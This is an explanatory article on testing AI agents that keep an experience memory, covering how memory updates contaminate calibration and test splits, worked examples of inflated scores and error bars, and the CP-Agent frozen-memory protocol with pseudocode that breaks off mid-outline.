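# Testing agents that learn from past successes: frozen memory, ordered data splits and audit logs

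## What is an experience memory, and what are calibration and test splits for?

An experience memory is a store of lessons from earlier problems that an AI agent can retrieve when it works on a new one. Here, an agent is a program that gives a large language model tools, so that the model can click through web pages, run code, read the results and choose its next step. Without a memory, an agent starts each problem from scratch and can repeat earlier mistakes. But memory complicates testing, because an agent that learns from every problem it works on will also learn from the problems in a test unless somebody prevents it.

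In their survey of self-improving AI systems, *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas*, Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2026) separate methods that change a model's weights from methods that change something outside them. The weights are the numbers inside the model that are set during training, and changing them means training it again. An experience memory is outside the weights, and is usually plain text that the surrounding program adds to the model's instructions.

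### The memory cycle

Suppose an agent is asked to find a customer's order on a shop's website. It attempts the task and gets feedback: a test passes or fails, the site returns an error, or a second model reads the record of the attempt and judges whether it worked. A language model then turns the record and the feedback into a short lesson, which the program saves. When a similar request arrives later, the program looks up the lesson and gives it to the model before work begins. That attempt produces its own feedback, which is used to write another lesson.

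*Agent Workflow Memory* (Wang, Mao and colleagues, 2024) writes the agent's choice of action as L(q, M, o) → a, where L is the language model, q the instruction, M the memory, o the current observation and a the action. When the agent learns a new lesson w, M becomes M + w and L stays the same. Because the action depends on both L and M, one model with two different memories can behave like two different agents. A success rate for the agent is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which memory the agent had at the time.

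A stored lesson can also be wrong. Ye, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents*, read the memories of a web-browsing agent and found repeated advice to use an API, a programming interface to the site. The agent had only a browser, so it could not follow the advice. Nobody had given this information to the model that wrote the lessons.

### Two early designs

Two designs, from 2024 and 2025, shaped much of the current approach. The earlier one, Agent Workflow Memory, stores lessons as workflows. A workflow is a reusable routine with a short description of its goal and a series of steps, each of which records the state of the page, the reasoning and the action. The model that writes the workflows is instructed to look for routines smaller than the whole request and to remove specific details. From a request to buy dry cat food on Amazon and have it delivered,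 it would keep the routine for searching for a product, with a blank in place of "dry cat food". Workflows can build on one another. On a map website, the agent first learned a routine for finding a place by its name, then used it as the start of a longer routine for finding the place's postal code.

Wang and colleagues tested the design in two modes. Offline, the model extracts all the workflows from a set of training examples, and the agent uses the same memory for every test problem. Online, the agent starts without workflows and attempts the test problems in order. After each attempt, an evaluator model labels the run a success or a failure, and successful runs supply new workflows for later problems. WebArena, a benchmark of 812 web-browsing tasks, has no training problems, so they used only the online mode there and drew both the workflows and the score from the same tasks.

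*ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025), published a year later, introduced a memory that stores strategies from successful attempts and also pitfalls from failed ones. Each memory item has a title, a one-sentence description and advice that is more general than a list of clicks. Agent Workflow Memory gives the model all its stored workflows for a website, whereas ReasoningBank selects only the lessons from similar tasks. It converts the new task into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, compares this with the earlier tasks, and fetches the lessons attached to the closest matches. The design needs no answer key because a language model judges whether each attempt succeeded, but the paper found that on a set of online-shopping tasks these judgments matched the true outcome 72.7% of the time.

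Neither design is state of the art in late 2026. Zhou and colleagues catalogue many successors, including MemRL, which uses the results of past tasks to learn which memories are worth retrieving, and systems that rewrite their own code along with their memory. Underlying models have also improved enough that an agent Ye and colleagues built without any memory roughly matched ReasoningBank's original score on WebArena. The two designs are still useful examples because the basic cycle is easy to see in them.

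### What each split is for

Machine learning has long split data into a training set and a test set so that systems aren't tested on examples they have already seen. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Hardt, 2025) describes the whole field as depending on this one simple trick. Developers may do whatever they like with the training set, then use the test set to rank the results. For an agent with an experience memory, the same idea leads to splitting the problems into three sets.

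The historical split is used only to build the memory. The agent can attempt these problems repeatedly, read the feedback and write down what it learned. Its success rate here does not count. For example, *MemDev-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of memory systems for coding agents, sets aside 2,987 historical tasks from 12 Python software projects, separate from the 344 tasks available for evaluation. The agent works through historical tasks in date order as its memory grows, and afterwards it can only read that memory.

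Developers use the calibration split to make their remaining choices, which may include picking the best version of the agent and setting a threshold for how sure it must be before it submits an answer. If it submits too readily, it will make false admissions, which are submitted answers that the hidden judge rejects. The hidden judge is a grader whose tests and verdicts the agent never sees. Developers use the split to measure how often false admissions happen at each setting, and they use the counts to calculate an error bound, such as "with 90% confidence, at most one submission in ten is wrong".

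Developers use the test split last and only once, for the final score, and change nothing afterwards. The calibration and test splits together are the target splits, which contain the problems on which the agent's performance matters.

The test problems are kept separate from the calibration problems because picking the version with the best calibration score also selects for luck, which inflates that score. If five versions of an agent would each solve exactly 40% of problems in the long run, and each is tried on 100 problems, chance alone moves each score up or down by about five percentage points. If the versions' luck is independent, the highest of the five scores will average nearly 46%. With twenty versions, it will average about 49%. On new problems, the winner will still average 40%, since it was never better than the others.

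Choosing a cutoff causes the same problem. If a developer lowers the cutoff until exactly 10% of the submitted answers are wrong, the 10% error rate is true of those problems by construction. Even nearly worthless confidence scores could produce it, if enough of the few answers above a high cutoff happened to be right. The winner's raw score isn't corrected for this selection, but statisticians can still get a valid error bound from the calibration split if they list the versions and cutoffs in advance and widen the bound to allow for all of them.

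How much this matters in practice is less clear than the arithmetic suggests. In 2019, *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* examined more than one hundred competitions on Kaggle, a website for machine-learning contests. Participants repeatedly checked their progress against one set of held-out data, and a second set, used only once, decided the final ranking. Comparing the two rankings gave little evidence of substantial overfitting, which means fitting a system to the accidents of particular data. This is reassuring about the repeated use of a public ranking, but less so about an agent with a memory, because the agent can keep the text of a problem and a working solution, while a contestant gets little more than a score from the ranking.

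### Exchangeability

Results on the calibration split are a guide to results on the test split only if the calibration examples are representative of the test examples. Similarly, a shopper can use the top twenty apples in a crate to estimate how many of the rest are bruised if the crate has been mixed thoroughly, but not if the grocer has put the best ones on top, however carefully the shopper checks them.

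The apples in the mixed crate are exchangeable, which means that every order of them was equally likely. In an agent's case, each apple stands for a problem together with the agent's attempts at it. Problems drawn independently from one source always meet this condition, but independence isn't required. Cards dealt from a well-shuffled deck are exchangeable, even though each card dealt changes which cards can come next.

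Benchmarks do not always list their tasks in random order. Ye and colleagues plotted the success rate of an agent without memory as it went through web tasks in their standard order. In two of the three sequences shown, the rate began around 75% and fell below 40% after roughly the 150th task, probably because the people who wrote the tasks started with simple ones. Anyone who calibrated on the first half of such a list and tested on the second would expect far too high a success rate. Shuffling the tasks fixes this only for an agent that stays the same throughout. An agent that is still learning attempts the first task with no lessons and the eightieth with lessons from up to 79 earlier tasks.

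### Contaminated weights and contaminated memory

Researchers call it contamination when test material reaches a system before or during the test. Most of the discussion concerns contamination of a model's weights, which can happen because language models train on vast amounts of internet text that can include benchmark questions with their answers. *Uncheatable Eval* (2026) notes that this can inflate scores, and that the overlap ranges from exact copies to paraphrases. A model that has seen the answer may recall it without being able to solve the problem.

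The usual defence is to test on new problems. *LiveCodeBench Pro* (2025), which builds on the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench, recounts that the earlier benchmark uses problems released after a model's knowledge cutoff, the date at which its training data end. A model whose weights were final in January cannot have trained on a problem written the following June. However, a new problem may be a reworked version of an old one, so a recent date does not prove that a test is clean, as *Uncheatable Eval* points out.

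An experience memory opens a second route for contamination, and the date of a problem does not protect against it. Suppose the January model attempts one of the June problems, the program stores a lesson from the attempt, and the next June problem needs the same trick. The model's weights are unchanged, but the text it reads now includes that lesson, which was added during the evaluation, after any cutoff date the benchmark's designers could have checked.

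*Assembling Insights for Agentic Machine Learning Engineering Systems* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) treats the two routes as separate problems and gives an example of how indirect the second route, through memory, can be. Its benchmark of Kaggle competitions includes the first and second Progress Prize contests of the AI Mathematical Olympiad. The second contest built on the first, and one of its gold-medal entries reused code from the first contest's winning solution. An agent with lessons from the second contest could therefore bring the winning approach to a test on the first, even if its developers had kept the first out of its memory and its model was trained before either contest opened. *Glasseek* (Pang, Su and colleagues, 2026) draws a similar line for web-search agents, between benchmark information that a model memorised in training and answers that it retrieves during the evaluation.

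Learning from a sequence of tasks is legitimate in itself, and Jin and colleagues point out that human practitioners gain experience this way. But if a score is meant to measure how a fixed agent handles problems it knows nothing about, lessons from the target splits have to stay out of the agent's memory until scoring is over.

*CP-Agent* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is the main worked example of this kind of evaluation. Its agent solves programming-contest problems and keeps a memory of past repairs to faulty code. The researchers built the memory from older problems and froze it before calibration and testing. They recorded later experience only in a log that the agent could not retrieve from.

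## How does an updating memory contaminate calibration and test results?

If CP-Agent had kept adding to its memory during calibration and testing, each problem could have changed how the agent handled the next. Wang and colleagues rejected that design because outcomes from the target splits would leak into the memory. Lessons from calibration problems can help with test problems, and those from early test problems with later ones. The hidden judge's verdicts can also get into the memory if the program uses them to decide which lessons to keep.

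### Lessons that pass between problems

Suppose a developer calibrates an agent on 100 problems and lets it save lessons throughout. The agent then starts the test with lessons it lacked for most of the calibration. If some test problems need the same tricks, it will solve more of them than the calibration results suggest. It may also judge its own answers more or less accurately. For example, a lesson such as "these are easy once you sort the input" could make it quicker to submit. Because the developer chose the cutoff for submitting answers by watching a less experienced agent, that cutoff may let through more or fewer false admissions in the test than it did in calibration.

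Many researchers deliberately let lessons pass from one test problem to the next, as in the online mode of Agent Workflow Memory. In *Dynamic Cheatsheet* (Suzgun, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025), a language model revises the memory throughout the test, using answers the agent has already given. The agent therefore never sees a problem's solution before attempting it.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) follow the same rule in the online tests in *Agentic Context Engineering*. Zhu, Shen and colleagues (2026) are especially open about the procedure in *EvoWeave*. Each run starts with an empty memory and goes through the test tasks in the benchmark's own order, and the agent can use whatever it writes down after one task in all later tasks. They test every memory design under the same conditions, so the comparison is fair, but each score still includes what the agent learned from the test.

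### Verdicts that decide what the agent remembers

A program that saves lessons from successful attempts must determine which attempts succeeded. The hidden judge would be the most accurate source, but using it gives the agent information it isn't supposed to have. This happens even if the agent never reads a verdict, because when the program keeps only lessons from attempts the judge accepted, a lesson's presence in memory shows that its attempt was accepted.

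In CP-Agent, Wang and colleagues examined 117 programs that had passed the public tests for their problems, and the hidden judge rejected 51 of them. A memory that relied on the public tests would have counted all 117 as successes, but with the hidden verdicts it would have counted only the 66 correct ones.

Researchers have good reason to want accurate verdicts, because a memory can spread a mistake to many later problems. The judge model's instructions in *AgentStream* (2026) therefore warn that a false success is worse than a false failure. *Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents* (2026) adds that once a stored score affects which memories an agent retrieves or trusts, the score works like a reward. If that score is the hidden judge's verdict, the agent is learning from the same grader that will produce its final result.

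Papers differ in how they handle correct labels. In *Self-Designed Evaluators and Warm Memory for Long-Horizon Agents*, Asgari, Kiciman and colleagues (2026) observe that most methods of this kind learn from benchmark labels, unit tests or success signals from the environment. They use the term "oracle ceiling" only for a method that reads the true verdict on every task. A deployed agent would have no such verdicts, so they report these results only to show how much any signal could help. *Meta Context Engineering via Agentic Skill Evolution* (2026) supplies correct labels to the methods it compares "when applicable", and one of its two modes runs through the test set in sequence. Zhang and colleagues mark which methods had labels, so readers can at least distinguish the two kinds of score.

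An agent's memory can exclude the official grader's verdicts and still take in lessons from the tasks. In Zhu and colleagues' experiments, the grader scores a task only after the agent has finished it, and the result never reaches the memory. Instead, a language model decides which attempts to treat as successes. CP-Agent blocks both verdicts and lessons. Its developers use hidden verdicts to compute error bounds on the calibration split, but never to write or retrieve memories.

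### An inflated score

An invented example shows the damage to the results. A test has 100 problems in 20 families of five nearly identical problems. The agent has a 0.5 chance of solving each problem in a family until it first succeeds. It then saves the method, which raises its chance to 0.9 on the family's remaining problems. Lessons from one family don't help with another.

When the agent reaches the k-th problem in a family, it still lacks the trick only if it failed on all k − 1 earlier ones, which has probability 0.5ᵏ⁻¹. Its chance of solving the problem is therefore

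0.5ᵏ⁻¹ × 0.5 + (1 − 0.5ᵏ⁻¹) × 0.9 = 0.9 − 0.4 × 0.5ᵏ⁻¹

| Problem in the family | Chance that the agent still lacks the trick | Chance that it solves the problem |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 100% | 50% |
| 2nd | 50% | 70% |
| 3rd | 25% | 80% |
| 4th | 12.5% | 85% |
| 5th | 6.25% | 87.5% |

The average of the last column is 74.5%, which is the expected score on the whole test. The same agent with a frozen memory that contains none of the families would have an expected score of 50%, so learning during the test has added 24.5 points.

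If the developer first calibrates on 100 other problems from the same 20 families and lets the memory grow during both calibration and testing, the expected score is 74.5% on the calibration split and 89.5% on the test split. The agent learns nearly all the tricks from the calibration problems before the test begins, so its calibration score is a poor predictor of its test score even though the two sets of problems are equally hard.

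The example assumes that the agent always recognises its own successes. An agent that relied on an unreliable judge would save some wrong tricks and gain less. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) found that updating can even do harm, so contamination doesn't always inflate the score.

Suzgun and colleagues report a real case that is more extreme than the invented one. They gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, 100 puzzles from the Game of 24, in which the player must combine four numbers with arithmetic to make 24. The model solved 10% with a basic prompt, 19% with more detailed instructions and a memory that stayed empty, and 99% with an updating memory. It reached 99% because early in the sequence it wrote a short Python program that tries every combination, saved it, and reused it for the rest. Since one program could solve them all, the 100 puzzles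 were in effect a single family of problems.

Most benchmarks are more varied than this, and the gains are smaller. Zhu and colleagues tested their updating memory on the standard test tasks of AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents operate simulated apps. On average across three models, agents completed 51.9% of tasks with the updating memory and 44.9% without a memory.

### One score for many agents

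Even if the score were not inflated, it would be hard to match to one version of the agent. In the invented example, the agent begins the test with a 50% success rate. By the end, it would solve almost 89% of further problems from the same 20 families, but still only 50% of problems from any others. The 74.5% is an average over all the versions of the agent during the test. A developer has to choose one version to deploy, and the score doesn't give the success rate of either the first or the last.

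The order of the problems can hide the change. If the test presents one problem from each family before returning for the second, the agent's expected success rate climbs from 50% on the first 20 problems to 87.5% on the last 20. But if the test finishes each family before starting the next, every block of five problems has the same expected score, and a plot of results over time would show no learning. The expected total is 74.5% in both cases because lessons in this example never carry over between families. Real agents' lessons do carry over, so the order can also affect their total.

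Updating its memory can also make an agent worse. *Do Self-Evolving Agents Forget?* (2026) tested agents on familiar subjects before and after they updated their memories with new tasks, and average accuracy fell from 83.9% to 81.6%. An agent near the end of a long test may therefore have lost some of what it could do at the start.

### Error bars that are too narrow

A test score also needs a margin of error, because scores vary from run to run. The usual measure is the standard error, the typical distance between one run's score and the average over many runs. For n problems and a success rate of p, the usual formula is √(p(1 − p)/n). In the invented example this gives √(0.745 × 0.255/100), or about 4.4 percentage points.

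The standard error formula assumes that success on one problem doesn't change the chance of success on another. An updating memory breaks this assumption, because an early success in a family raises the agent's chances on the rest of that family and an early failure leaves them low. Calculating the true standard error starts with the number of problems the agent solves in each family of five, which depends heavily on when it first succeeds.

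| First success in the family | Probability | Average number solved out of five |
|---|---|---|
| 1st problem | 50% | 4.6 |
| 2nd problem | 25% | 3.7 |
| 3rd problem | 12.5% | 2.8 |
| 4th problem | 6.25% | 1.9 |
| 5th problem | 3.125% | 1 |
| Never | 3.125% | 0 |

The overall average is 3.725 problems per family, which is 74.5% of five, as before. The variance, meaning the average squared distance from that figure, comes from two sources:

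- The averages in the table differ from one another. Weighting their squared distances from 3.725 by the probabilities gives 1.364.
- Once the agent has the trick, it can still fail. Each later problem adds 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 to the variance, and there are 3.0625 such problems in an average family, which gives 0.276.

Together these give a variance of 1.64 per family. The 20 families are independent, so their variances add up to 32.8. The square root is 5.7 problems out of 100, so the true standard error is 5.7 percentage points.

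A developer who used the ordinary formula would report a 95% confidence interval of plus or minus about 8.5 points, but intervals of that width would contain the long-run average only about 86% of the time. The 100 problems give about as much precision as 58 independent ones. With the frozen memory, each problem is a separate coin flip, and the ordinary formula correctly gives 5 points.

The error bars are too narrow because luck carries over from one problem to the next. Learning alone would not have this effect. If the agent picked up the trick from its first attempt in each family, whether or not the attempt succeeded, its expected score would be 82%. The true standard error would be 3.5 points, and the formula would slightly overestimate it at 3.8. Real agents probably fall in between, since many of them save lessons from failures but learn more from a working solution.

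For 99 successes in 100 attempts at the Game of 24, the formula gives a standard error of one point, which suggests that another run would almost certainly score in the high nineties. This is badly misleading because nearly all of the score depended on one discovery early in the sequence. When Suzgun and colleagues gave the same memory system to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it kept doing the arithmetic by hand and improved only from 12% to 14%. This result illustrates a run without the discovery, but it can't be used to estimate how often GPT-4o would miss it, because the models are different.

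Researchers can get a more realistic margin of error by repeating the whole sequence from an empty memory and measuring how much the scores vary. Asgari and colleagues run five such repeats. Zhu and colleagues do not claim statistical significance, and they note that a proper test would have to account for tasks built from shared templates, which are the real-world version of the families above. The same problem affects calibration, because the error bounds in CP-Agent also assume that results on different problems are independent.

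### Is this cheating or learning?

The agent in the example attempts each problem before it can learn from it, and it picks up each trick by solving a problem, not by looking anything up. *Evo-Memory* (2025) turns ordinary benchmarks into sequences of tasks to measure this kind of learning, and Zhu and colleagues describe their setting as "continual learning over an evaluation stream".

Whether users benefit from the gain depends on which problems they bring after the test. Suppose the developer freezes the memory when the test ends and deploys the agent. It will solve almost 89% of problems from the same 20 families, which is more than its test score of 74.5%, but only 50% of problems from new families. Users who bring only new kinds of problems will therefore get none of the 24.5-point gain. For the agent to match its test score, about 63% of users' problems would have to come from the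 old families.

The 74.5% score can be a fair forecast for an agent that keeps learning after deployment, even on entirely new families. This requires a similar stream of problems, with families also coming in groups of five, and an agent that can still tell when it has succeeded. But such a forecast needs its own scoring methods and a different margin of error.

Kaufman and colleagues (2012), in *Leakage in Data Mining*, define leakage as the introduction of information about the target that "should not be legitimately available to mine from". In their account, whether information is legitimate depends on what the model is for. Their remedy includes a "learn-predict separation", under which a system should finish learning before it makes the predictions that count. An agent with an updating memory breaks this separation because it keeps learning after each prediction.

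According to DataEval's *Data Leakage*, a guide for machine-learning practitioners, Kapoor and Narayanan (2022) distinguish between tests that fail to separate training and test data cleanly and tests whose data do not represent the population that the claim is about. The invented agent can have both problems. It learns from the test problems, and because those problems often repeat the same families, they won't represent real use if users bring new families.

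The standard advice for data that come in groups is to keep each group on one side of the split. UCSB Library's *Data leakage*, a teaching page, gives the example of chest X-rays, where having images of the same patient in both the training and test sets is likely to make the test result too optimistic. For an agent, the equivalent is to put all five problems of a family into the same split. This would stop the agent from learning tricks on the calibration problems and reusing them on the test problems. But within the test split, the agent could still learn the trick from a family's first problem and use it on the other four. Only freezing the memory, or resetting it before every problem, prevents that.

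Letting an agent learn from the hidden judge's verdicts during a test is harder to defend than letting it learn lessons from earlier problems. An agent that keeps learning after deployment will have earlier problems to draw on, so a test of that ability can reasonably allow this. But it will usually not have a perfect grader to confirm which of its answers were right. Unless users will provide that confirmation, a score that depends on it overstates what the agent can do, even if the agent keeps learning and the same families of problems recur.

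## How does the split-ordered protocol work, step by step?

In the split-ordered protocol, developers first build the memory, then calibrate the agent with the memory frozen, and finally test the agent with everything frozen. CP-Agent uses programming-contest problems from a different period for each stage.

| Stage | Problems | Period | What may still change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build | 387 | July to December 2024 | The memory |
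| Calibrate | 166 | January to March 2025 | Only the choice between five versions of the agent |
| Test | 167 | April to June 2025 | Nothing |

The problems come from LiveCodeBench Pro, which groups them into dated batches, so Wang and colleagues could assign whole batches to each split. Every test problem is therefore newer than anything in the memory, as it would be for an agent in use. The drawback of splitting by date is that contest problems can change from one quarter to the next. The test split has 97 easy, 57 medium and 13 hard problems.

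The researchers also ran the chosen agent on ICPC-Eval, a set of 118 problems from recent university programming contests. They used the same frozen memory and did not calibrate again.

### How CP-Agent works on a problem

CP-Agent has to write a C++ program that solves the problem within limits on time and memory. The hidden judge for *LiveCodeBench Pro* accepts the program only if it passes every hidden test. The agent does see a few public tests, and it has three tools for finding its own mistakes:

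- The Hypothesis Prober runs short pieces of code, so the agent can check an idea on small cases before it builds a whole solution on it.
- The Solution Validator runs a complete program on the public tests. When a test fails, it returns the input, the expected output and the program's actual output.
- Test Augmentation makes up to 32 further test inputs. To find the right outputs, it runs 16 simple, slow programs that try every possibility, and it accepts an output if at least nine of them agree.

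All three tools give the agent visible evidence, which it may use at any stage. If its program fails a public test on a test problem, the agent can still read the feedback and repair the program. Freezing the memory only stops the agent from carrying what it learned to the next problem.

### Turning repaired failures into lessons

On the 387 historical problems, CP-Agent learns from failures that it later repairs. For each of these failures, it collects the failed program, the visible evidence of the failure, and the first later program for the same problem that passed the visible tests. If the agent fails twice and passes on its third attempt, it collects two records, both with the third program as the repair.

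In symbols, let qᵣ be the r-th historical problem, sᵣₜ the agent's t-th program for it, and fᵣₜ the feedback on that program. If program t fails and program u is the first later one to pass, the agent extracts the experience

eᵣₜ = Exp(qᵣ, sᵣₜ, sᵣᵤ, fᵣₜ)

and adds it to the memory:

Mᵣ₊₁ = Update(Mᵣ, eᵣₜ)

Here Mᵣ is the agent's memory when it starts problem r, and Mᵣ₊₁ is its memory when it starts the next. Exp stands for a language model that compares the failed and repaired programs and writes a lesson. The lesson has five short fields: what the agent was doing, what went wrong, how it fixed the problem, what the fix achieved, and one sentence of reusable advice. In one sample lesson in CP-Agent's instructions, a loop ran one step too far and read past the end of an array. The fix was to change `i<=n` to `i<n`.

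The agent reads the memory while still building it, so a lesson from the tenth problem can help with the eleventh. This does no harm, because the agent isn't scored on the historical split.

The agent stores a lesson only after it repairs a failed attempt, so it stores nothing from problems that it solves on the first attempt or never solves. The memory therefore covers problems of medium difficulty for that agent and provides little help with the hardest ones.

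The repair also only has to pass the visible tests, so some lessons may come from programs that would fail the hidden judge. Developers could filter out those lessons by running the hidden judge on historical problems, which would not contaminate the test, but the remaining lessons would then depend on verdicts that a deployed agent usually lacks.

### Two banks of lessons

CP-Agent keeps its lessons in two banks. The general bank holds up to 20 lessons that apply to almost any program, such as how to avoid syntax errors, missing libraries and badly formatted output. The algorithm bank holds lessons about particular techniques, sorted into 68 categories under eight headings. For example, "Shortest Path" is a category under "Graph Theory". Each category can hold up to 10 lessons, so the two banks together can hold at most 700.

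A language model decides where each new lesson belongs, compares it with the lessons already there, and rejects it if it repeats one of them. Wang and colleagues instruct the model to treat a lesson as a duplicate if it restates an existing lesson in different words, or if it is a special case or generalisation of one. The model can then reject a broad lesson because a narrow one arrived earlier, so the order of the historical problems can affect what ends up in memory. When a bank or category is full, the model uses the same similarity test to choose which lessons to keep.

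The general bank filled up quickly, probably because simple coding errors, such as a missing semicolon, vary little. The algorithm bank kept growing as the agent met new types of problem.

The agent gets lessons from the two banks in different ways. The program adds 10 general lessons to the agent's instructions on every problem. To get lessons from the algorithm bank, the agent first has to predict the problem's category, and it then receives up to five lessons from that category. If it predicts the wrong category, it may never see a lesson that would have helped.

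Even a correct prediction may retrieve only general advice. In one published run, the agent had to find the best strategy for a dice game. It asked for lessons on "Probabilistic DP", a technique for calculating expected outcomes step by step. The advice it got was to look for a simpler mathematical approach when a complicated solution is hard to debug. The agent said this might be useful later and continued with its own analysis.

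### Freezing the memory

After the last historical problem, the developers make a read-only copy of the memory, called M*. For every problem i in the calibration and test splits, the freezing rule is

Mᵢ = M*

The agent starts every target problem with the same lessons, whatever happened on earlier target problems, so its memory is the same on the last test problem as on the first calibration problem.

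The agent still needs working notes on the current problem, including its failed programs and the feedback on them. These notes can change freely, but the next problem starts without them. If the agent repairs a failure on a target problem, the program can still extract a lesson, but it sends that lesson to the audit log, which the agent cannot retrieve from.

At the end of each problem, the program checks a setting called the write mode, which determines whether lessons go into the memory or the log. The same agent can therefore learn during the build stage, stay fixed during calibration and testing, and resume learning after deployment.

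### What else the developers freeze

The memory is one setting in a list that Wang and colleagues call the controller manifest. They fixed every value below before calibration began.

| Setting | Value in CP-Agent |
|---|---|
| Prompts | Fixed instructions for the model |
| Decoding (how the model picks each next word) | The model's default randomness, or always the likeliest word where the model supports this |
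| Hypothesis Prober | Fixed tool; the model decides when to use it |
| Generated tests | At most 32 inputs per problem and five retries; 9 of 16 programs must agree |
| Submission gate | The program must pass the public tests and any generated tests |
| General lessons | 10 added to the instructions, from a bank of at most 20 |
| Algorithm lessons | Up to 5 retrieved from a category of at most 10 |
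| Routing | Eight headings and 68 categories |
| Removal of duplicates | A language model compares each new lesson with the existing ones |
| Number of attempts | One on LiveCodeBench Pro, up to five on ICPC-Eval |
| Memory | The snapshot M*, read-only |
| Write mode | Audit log only |

The researchers used the calibration problems to decide how many of the tools to switch on. They declared five versions in advance. The simplest was the language model alone. The next three added the Solution Validator, the Hypothesis Prober and Test Augmentation, one at a time, and the last also added the memory. They ran all five on the calibration problems and chose the full version because it had the highest certificate, a lower bound on a version's chance of success before any false admission.

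Only that version used the memory, so the developers could use calibration to decide whether the agent should have the lessons, but not to change their content. They then froze the winning version and moved on to the test split.

### Why freezing the memory alone is not enough

An agent's behaviour depends on more than its stored lessons, and developers can leak information from the target splits through any setting they can still change, most obviously the prompt. Suppose a developer reads the failures on the test problems, notices that many programs used numbers too large for their variables, and adds "watch for integer overflow" to the prompt. The memory is unchanged, but the agent has gained a lesson from the test. In CP-Agent, this edit would be especially close to adding a lesson to memory, because the program already adds the general lessons to the same instructions.

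Changing the retrieval settings can have a similar effect without adding any text. If a developer renames the categories after seeing some test results, or raises the number of retrieved lessons from five to ten, the agent will read different advice from the same memory. Changing the submission gate would not affect the lessons, but it would change how often the agent makes false admissions. The calibration results would then no longer describe the agent being tested.

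Some memory systems also keep records of how useful each lesson has been. Pu, Tang and Zhang (2026), in *COUNTERMEM*, describe one that stores tested corrections to failed actions. Each correction has a reuse score u, which starts at zero. During the build stage, the program updates it after each use:

new u = 0.7 × old u + 0.3 × y

where y is 1 if the correction helped, 0 if it made no difference and −1 if it did harm. To rank corrections for a new problem, the program adds 0.2 × u to a measure of how similar the situations are.

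Suppose developers froze the corrections but forgot to freeze the reuse scores. Two corrections have similarities of 0.70 and 0.65 to a test problem, and both start with u = 0, so the first ranks higher. If the second helped on an earlier test problem, its u would rise to 0.3 and its total to 0.65 + 0.06 = 0.71, putting it ahead. The outcome of one test problem would then change the advice for another, even though the stored corrections stayed the same.

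Pu and colleagues avoid this by freezing the reuse scores along with the corrections. They may log how often the agent uses a correction during the test, but those counts must never affect retrieval. A small neural network decides whether to use or ignore a retrieved correction. They train this network after the memory is complete, on problems outside the test, and freeze it before testing begins.

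*Does a Self-Learning Migration Agent Learn?* (Grynets, Babenko and colleagues, 2026) approaches the same problem from the other direction, by listing everything that may change while the agent learns. The agent translates database code from Oracle to PostgreSQL. Between snapshots, learning may change its stored experience, its choice of strategy, its confidence in each rule and the weights it uses for retrieval. The model, prompts, randomness, tool permissions and token budgets stay constant. During a test, all of these are read-only, and the researchers never use test outputs to adjust the memory, the strategy or any other setting. This list makes it easier to trace a change in the score to its cause.

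Freezing the memory also does little good if the test problems helped to build it. *Beyond Self-Reflection* (2026) describes a memory that stores nothing from evaluation runs, but the paper's main results come from new attempts at the tasks that supplied the lessons. These results show how well the agent can use experience on familiar tasks. A separate experiment tested it on unfamiliar tasks, none of which had been used to build the memory.

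Wang and colleagues would let developers compare several snapshots, routing rules or retrieval budgets on the calibration split, provided the developers list every option in advance.

### One lesson from start to finish

An invented example shows how the rules apply to a single lesson. In a historical problem from October 2024, the task is to find the cheapest route from town A to town B. The direct road costs 2. The road from A to C costs 3, but the traveller is paid 2 for taking the road from C to B, so the route through C costs 1.

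The agent uses Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard method for finding cheapest routes. The algorithm settles the cost of the nearest town first and does not reconsider it, which is safe only if no road has a negative cost. The program settles B's cost at 2 and prints the wrong answer. The agent then switches to a method that handles negative costs, and its program passes.

| Step | What happens | Writing to the retrievable memory |
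|---|---|---|
| First attempt, October 2024 problem | The program prints 2, but the public test expects 1. | **Not yet.** There is no repair to learn from. |
| Second attempt | The new program passes the visible tests. | **Allowed.** The agent stores "Check that no cost is negative before using Dijkstra" under Shortest Path. |
| Remaining historical problems | The agent finds more lessons about shortest paths. | **Allowed.** It can add lessons, reject duplicates and drop old lessons if the category is full. |
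| End of the historical split | The developers copy the memory as M*. | **Ends here.** |
| A calibration problem, February 2025 | The agent reads the Dijkstra lesson, makes a different mistake and repairs it. | **Forbidden.** The new lesson goes to the audit log. |
| Hidden verdicts on calibration problems | The developers count successes and false admissions. | **Forbidden.** The agent never sees the verdicts. |
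| Choice of version | The developers pick one of the five versions. | **Forbidden.** They cannot edit the lessons or the prompts. |
| A test problem, May 2025 | The problem is about delivery routes, some of which earn a subsidy. The agent predicts "Shortest Path", retrieves the lesson and avoids Dijkstra. | **Forbidden.** The agent can only read. |
| A failed public test on the same problem | The agent reads the feedback and corrects its program. | **Forbidden.** The feedback goes into the working notes for this problem, and any lesson goes to the audit log. |
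| The next test problem | The agent starts with M* and empty working notes. | **Forbidden.** |
| Final score | The developers add up the hidden verdicts. | **Forbidden** until the evaluation is over. |

The agent's experience helps it on the May problem, and this gain is legitimate because the agent learned the lesson seven months earlier from a problem in another split. It would have had the same lesson wherever the May problem came in the test.

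### A version for other agents

Wang and colleagues have published CP-Agent's code, with scripts for running it on both benchmarks. The outline below leaves out the parts specific to programming contests. An agent that works on websites, for example, could treat a completed order as its visible sign of success. If the agent has a trained component that selects memories, developers should finish training it before calibration, using only problems outside the target splits.

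```
PREPARE
  split the problems into HISTORICAL, CALIBRATION and TEST
      (no overlaps; keep closely related problems together)
  list the VERSIONS of the agent to compare
      (fix each one's prompts, tools, retrieval, routing,
       decoding, submission gate and number of attempts)
  write down the rule for choosing between them

BUILD                                  write mode: MEMORY
  memory = empty
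  for each problem in HISTORICAL:
      attempt it, reading from memory
      for each failure with a later visible success:
          lesson = summarise(problem, failure, feedback, repair)
          add lesson to memory unless it is a duplicate
  snapshot = read-only copy of memory
      (include reuse scores and anything else that affects retrieval)

CALIBRATE                              write mode: AUDIT LOG ONLY
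  for each version in VERSIONS:
      for each problem in CALIBRATION:
          start with the snapshot and empty working notes
          attempt the problem using visible feedback only
          send any new lesson to the audit log
          record the hidden verdict where the agent cannot read it
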